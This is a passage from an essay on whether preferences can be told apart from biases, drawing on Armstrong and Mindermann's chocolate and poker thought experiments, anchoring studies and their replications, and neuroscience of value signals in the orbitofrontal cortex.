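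That estimate would be a second-hand human judgement. It might vary with the language of the question, as newspaper reports of crimes do, and it might be too low if people generally overestimate how rational others are. Researchers usually score these systems by how closely they match people's judgements, so a machine that judged temptation exactly as people do would get a perfect score even if people were wrong about it.

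## Whether preferences and biases are different things inside a person

If temptation and wanting were separate processes in the smoker's brain, scientists could measure each one and check whether people judge temptation correctly. They would have to know what the parts of the brain mean as well as how they connect. Armstrong calls this structured white-box knowledge, and he used simple imaginary agents to work out what someone who had it might look for.

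### Two reasons to pay £3

One of these agents watches a film scene and then decides how much to pay for a bar of chocolate. In one version of the scene, a character wonders what to pay for the same bar and spins a wheel, which lands on either £0.01 or £100. The agent pays £1 after the low number and £3 after the high one. In another version, a character eats the bar, and the agent sees whether it has nuts. The agent pays £1 for a bar without nuts and £3 for a bar with them.

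One detail of the scene triples the price in both the wheel case and the nuts case. The behaviour itself therefore doesn't justify treating the two responses differently, although most people would call the response to the wheel a bias and the response to the nuts a preference.

Armstrong divides the agent into two parts, a *modeller* and an *assessor*, which both receive everything the agent sees. The modeller selects the facts that seem to matter and sends them to the assessor with a question. The assessor returns a price, which the modeller announces. After the scene with the nuts, the question is in effect "How much is a bar of chocolate with nuts worth?" After the scene with the wheel, it is just "How much is a bar of chocolate worth?" The modeller leaves out the wheel, but the assessor has received that scene too, and the number affects the price it returns.

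Armstrong then assumes that any fact the modeller leaves out of its question is irrelevant to the agent's reward function. The wheel's effect is therefore a bias. The nuts are in the question, so the agent's response to them is probably a preference.

An agent with a different internal structure could pay the same prices. Its modeller includes the wheel but not the nuts, while its assessor still responds to the nuts. Under the same assumption, this agent cares about the number on the wheel and has an irrational bias towards nuts. Armstrong accepts that conclusion, though he wouldn't call the agent human.

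So two agents that always behave identically can still have different preferences if they are wired differently inside. Armstrong acknowledges that this means giving up algorithmic equivalence, the principle that programs with the same outputs count as the same. A machine that copied the café-goer's policy perfectly might have different preferences from hers.

The assumption seems to misclassify some cases. Suppose someone likes a chocolate because of a pinch of salt she never consciously notices. Her modeller leaves out the salt, so her liking for it counts as a bias. A manager who deliberately considers an applicant's race has made race part of the question, so his prejudice probably counts as a preference, even if he would be ashamed of it on reflection. The rule identifies what a person treats as relevant, which often but not always matches what they want.

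People might disagree about Armstrong's rude vendor, whose customers pay less for the same chocolate, partly because rudeness can affect customers in different ways. One customer may think, "I don't want to give this man my money." Her modeller has included the rudeness, so she has a preference about whom she buys from. Another may not think about the vendor at all, but the insult puts him in a bad mood, which makes the chocolate seem less appealing. For him, the lower price reflects a bias, so neither label fits both customers.

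### A poker call for money or love

The poker player Alice, who may want to win Bob's money or to flatter him by losing, presents a different problem. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, she holds two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. She has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the other two tens, one of the 990 pairs he could have. But he has been playing very confidently, so she may still expect to lose.

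In this hand, her two possible reward functions are exact opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that she is rational, so an observer could tell what she wanted by measuring only whether she expected to win. That measurement is much less than a full account of her brain, but without the assumption of rationality, it would not be enough to show what she wanted.

Alice herself may not know which she wants. A commenter on *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* noted that people with two nearly equal desires sometimes settle on one afterwards. If Alice ends up with Bob, she will decide that she wanted Bob. In that case, even a perfect scan at the moment of the call would show no settled preference between the two.

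### Prices from a social security number

Armstrong's standard example of a bias is anchoring. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested it in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students wrote down whether they would buy it for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay for it. Some of the purchases could go ahead, under rules that made it in the students' interest to answer honestly.

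The fifth of students with the lowest digits would pay $16 for the keyboard on average, while the fifth with the highest would pay $56. Their prices depended heavily on an irrelevant number, yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lesser one.

Ariely and colleagues concluded that the students had no exact prices in mind beforehand. Suppose a student whose number is 25 thinks an ordinary wine is worth somewhere from $5 to $30 to her, and a rare one somewhere from $10 to $50. She could reasonably say yes or no to paying $25 for the ordinary wine. If she says yes, then to be consistent she has to price both wines above $25 and the rare one above the ordinary one. Her later choices will look as if they come from stable preferences, even though their level depends on an arbitrary first answer.

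Lack of information about the products doesn't seem to be the explanation. In another experiment, 132 people, mostly students, heard an unpleasant noise for 30 seconds, so they knew what it was like, and then named the payment they would need to hear more of it. Those first asked about a payment of 10 cents wanted 40 cents on average, those first asked about 50 cents wanted 60, and those who had seen no number wanted 44.

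Other researchers have had mixed results with the shopping experiment. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis) found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) compared the earlier results with its own. The table shows the ratio of what people with the highest fifth of numbers would pay to what people with the lowest fifth would pay. A ratio of 1 means no effect.

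| Experiment | Participants | Ratio, depending on the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | 55 | 2.2 to 3.5 |
| Swedish replication | 116 | 2.1 to 2.7 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 78 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Yoon and colleagues, first study | 116 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

In their first study, Yoon and colleagues found that each extra dollar in the random number raised prices by about 19 cents on average. The effect on chocolates was the smallest and not statistically significant. They tried different sources of random numbers, ways of recruiting people and cover stories, but none of these explained why the earlier results differed so much.

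Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, calculated that the data from one apparent failure to replicate the noise experiment were consistent both with no effect and with a fairly large one. Nearly half of the participants' prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low number to reduce them.

The evidence for anchoring in general is stronger. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results and finds a large average effect, even after allowing for publication bias. People shown high numbers and people shown low ones give answers that differ by about 0.8 standard deviations. But the effect seems to be smaller or absent when the numbers are random or when people have an incentive to answer well, and both conditions apply to the shopping experiment. Some studies outside the laboratory have also found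 smaller effects than the original studies did. FORRT's *A field experiment to estimate the effects of anchoring and framing* records a 2025 replication of a study of whether residents would buy equipment to manage water runoff. The estimated effect was 3.4%, with a margin of error that included zero.

Another reason to rely on other teams' results is that a journal has retracted a 2002 paper by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. Uri, Joe and Leif (2026) concluded in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* that the paper's data showed severe tampering or fabrication, and Ariely has said that his surviving records can't answer the questions about it. This is his second retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*. Neither retraction concerns the anchoring paper, and the Swedish results and those of Yoon and colleagues suggest that its main effect is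 real, though perhaps smaller than first reported.

### Whether anchoring is a mistake

Some cognitive scientists argue that anchoring is a sensible use of limited thinking time. In their model, a person starts from the number they have just heard and repeatedly considers small changes to it, accepting a change more often if the new figure is more plausible. After enough changes, the starting number would no longer affect the person's estimate. But each change takes time, and at some point the gain in accuracy isn't worth the extra time.

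In a simplified example, someone's starting estimate is $40 too high, and each round of thought removes a fifth of the remaining error. Each dollar of error costs 1 cent on average, and each round of thought takes time worth 3 cents. The first round saves 8 cents by removing $8 of error. The fifth saves 3.3 cents, but the sixth would save only 2.6, so the person should stop after five, with the estimate still $13 too high. Someone who started $40 too low would stop $13 too low, and an experimenter who compared the two would find anchoring.

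Treating the starting number as a clue may also be sensible, because in ordinary conversation someone who asks whether a bottle costs more than $50 usually has a reason for mentioning $50. The model also predicts that people will adjust further when accuracy matters more to them, which fits the weaker effects found with incentives.

Nobody has settled how anchoring works. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no evidence that people's estimates move steadily away from the anchor in one direction. That counts against an older explanation, in which people adjust from the anchor and stop at the first plausible figure they reach. It counts less against the model of limited thinking time, which allows estimates to move in either direction.

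If the model is right, anchoring may serve people's preferences too well to count as a bias, because people would rather do other things than spend an afternoon working out what a keyboard is worth. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that one could in theory reclassify many biases this way, as good use of limited computation in some set of environments. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it assumes people want roughly what evolution selects for, which is certainly false.

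Experts therefore disagree about the standard example of a bias, but hardly anyone thinks that the students wanted to pay prices close to their social security numbers. Labelling this behaviour "not a preference" is safe on either view, but labelling it "a mistake" could lead a learner to treat every shortcut that leaves some error as a mistake. The learner might then insist on researching tuna for someone who always buys the same brand to save time.

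In Armstrong's auction, a random number moves the bid for milk chocolate between €30 and €50. A learner that treats anchoring as a distortion of a fixed value will discount the number and conclude that the chocolate is worth €40 to the buyer. If Ariely and colleagues are right, there may be no such value, only a range of prices the buyer would accept. A learner acting for the buyer could still buy the chocolate at €25 and refuse it at €55, but at €42 it should not claim to know what the buyer wanted. It could learn this from labels that gave a range of prices, but not from labels that gave a single corrected price.

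### Looking for value in the brain

Many neuroscientists believe the brain has a *common value signal*, meaning activity that represents how much each option is worth to a person on a single scale. Such a signal would let someone compare an apple with an hour of free time. The main candidate region is the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes.

There is considerable evidence for such a signal. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* describes cells in that region that respond to the subjective value of the goods on offer and combine several features of each good. When the activity of these cells varies, choices tend to vary with it. Rolls et al. (2025), in *Reward specific satiety and motivation*, review primate recordings in which neurons responded less to the taste, sight and smell of a food once the animal had eaten its fill. The animal presumably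 wanted the food less, although the food itself hadn't changed.

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that activity in this region is correlated with value but doubt that it represents value. People pay more attention to things they want and prepare more vigorous movements to get them, so activity related to attention or movement would also be correlated with value. Some neurons in the region become less active as value rises, and most show no relationship with it. Because a typical experiment has only three or four options, neurons that only identify each option could by chance appear to rank them by value.

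The neurons' responses also often depend on the other options available. In one of the original studies, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the other option was better and strongly to the same reward when the other option was worse. Hayden and Niv think this looks more like the result of a comparison than a value used to make one.

They add that an animal can choose well without calculating the value of each option. Suppose four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal that learns only which actions to favour may end up with tendencies to choose them of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always gets 3 drops, but those tendencies don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

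People sometimes behave as if they had learned in this way. In an experiment that Hayden and Niv describe, participants learned which of two options was more likely to win and which of two others was less likely to lose. They then chose between the worse winning option and the better losing option. They tended to pick the better losing option, even though the other sometimes won. They seem to have remembered that this option was the right choice in its pair, but not how much it was worth.

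If much of human choice works like this, a scan of the café-goer as she leaves home might find a tendency to walk across town but no estimate of what the noodles are worth. She could still want something, because she could only have learned that tendency if something in her brain treated earlier meals as good. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that this kind of learning presupposes rewards in some sense. But researchers would then have to study how she responds when the noodles arrive, and ask whether her brain still treats the meal as good.

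### A value signal that includes the anchor

Hayden and Niv propose stricter tests. If neurons represent value on a single scale, they should respond to a new combination of two rewards of 0.1 ml of juice much as they do to a single reward of 0.2 ml. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tested this. The response should also stay the same when an experimenter makes people prefer something without making it worth more, for example by repeatedly drawing their attention to it, but activity in the supposed value regions changes when experimenters shift preferences by such methods.

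This suggests that an anchor might affect the same activity. Suppose researchers found a signal that perfectly predicted what each business student would pay for the keyboard. The signal would be higher for students with higher social security numbers. If the researchers counted it as the students' preference, they would be counting the effect of the anchor as part of what the students wanted.

In Armstrong's chocolate model, such a signal would correspond to the assessor's reply. That reply is £3 both after a high number and after a bar with nuts, so someone who could read only the reply couldn't tell the bias from the taste. The two cases differ in the question the modeller sent. Researchers would therefore need to find out which facts the brain treats as relevant before it arrives at a value. The recordings described here don't show that, and it isn't clear that human brains have separate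 parts corresponding to a modeller and an assessor.

Even if some neurons ignored the anchor, it would be hard to establish that they represent the real preference. Hayden and Niv explain that researchers identify value neurons by matching their activity to what people choose. To show that some neurons represent value and not mere choice, researchers would need cases in which the two differ, but they have no measure of value apart from choice with which to identify those cases. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". It is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, but it arises even when researchers can record directly from the brain. A structural assumption could resolve it, for instance that random numbers don't change what a keyboard is worth to someone, but then the assumption, rather than the recordings, would separate preference from bias.

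### What people would prevent in themselves

Armstrong's later version of the chocolate agent adds a different kind of assumption, based on the agent's view of itself. The agent predicts its own future prices but forgets that the wheel will affect them. Armstrong suggests that this prediction, though wrong, may still correctly describe what the agent values. The case for this is stronger if the agent sometimes knows about the effect and, whenever it does, stops its future self from seeing the number. An agent that hid the number but didn't try to hide the nuts would be treating the number's influence as a problem and the nuts as a reason.

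Under this test, an influence is a bias if the person would disown it or try to prevent it. The test works better for the salted chocolate than the rule about the modeller, because most people who learned that they liked the salt would see no reason to resist it. It also correctly classes a manager's prejudice as a bias when the manager would rather not have it.

Bisin and Hyndman (2014), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, found that many students wanted to set themselves deadlines for tasks, which suggests they saw their own delays as something to resist. *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, which repeated one of the experiments in the retracted 2002 paper, found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on performance. Even if a deadline doesn't help, a student who asks for one shows that they want to resist delaying,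 provided they believed it would help and weren't just trying to look conscientious.

But people can act in advance against their good intentions as well as their temptations. A smoker may throw away a packet on Sunday night to stop themselves smoking on Monday. The same smoker may hide a packet in the garage in December because they expect to resolve to quit in January. Both acts are attempts to control a later self, so an observer must first decide which self has the smoker's real preferences before counting one act as resisting a bias and the other as giving in to it.

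One problem with asking people which influences they endorse is that their judgements depend on how the question is put. Ariely and colleagues describe a study of two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to a district and another who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. People who judged the candidates separately rated the first more highly, while those who compared them side by side preferred the second. An observer who took the separate ratings as the voters' real values would conclude that the comparison had made them too forgiving, whereas one who trusted the comparison would conclude that the separate ratings gave the conviction too much weight.

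The same kind of reversal could happen with the rude vendor. If someone asks a customer whether a stranger's manners should affect how much she pays for chocolate, she may say no and so disown the effect of his rudeness. But she may also say no, and so endorse the effect, when asked whether she should have to give money to a man who insulted her.

Reflection may not settle the matter either. A commenter on Armstrong's work imagined a philosopher who uses heroin and keeps changing his mind about whether it satisfies his real preferences. The experience of taking it stays the same, but he is persuaded by an argument one year and a brain scan the next. A machine might try to predict what he would conclude after enough thought, but he might never reach a stable view. Armstrong replied that whether a drive is a value or a bias is "fundamentally indeterminate in principle", but that people can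 make some good judgements in practice.

Researchers could find those judgements by asking people about each influence in several ways and using only the answers that stay the same. Most people would probably disown the effect of a random number however the question was worded, and few would disown a liking for nuts. Answers about the rude vendor would change with the wording, so that case would go unlabelled, and the case of the philosopher's heroin might too. A machine trained on the remaining labels would have reliable examples, but it would learn least about the unlabelled cases, where people most need correct judgements.
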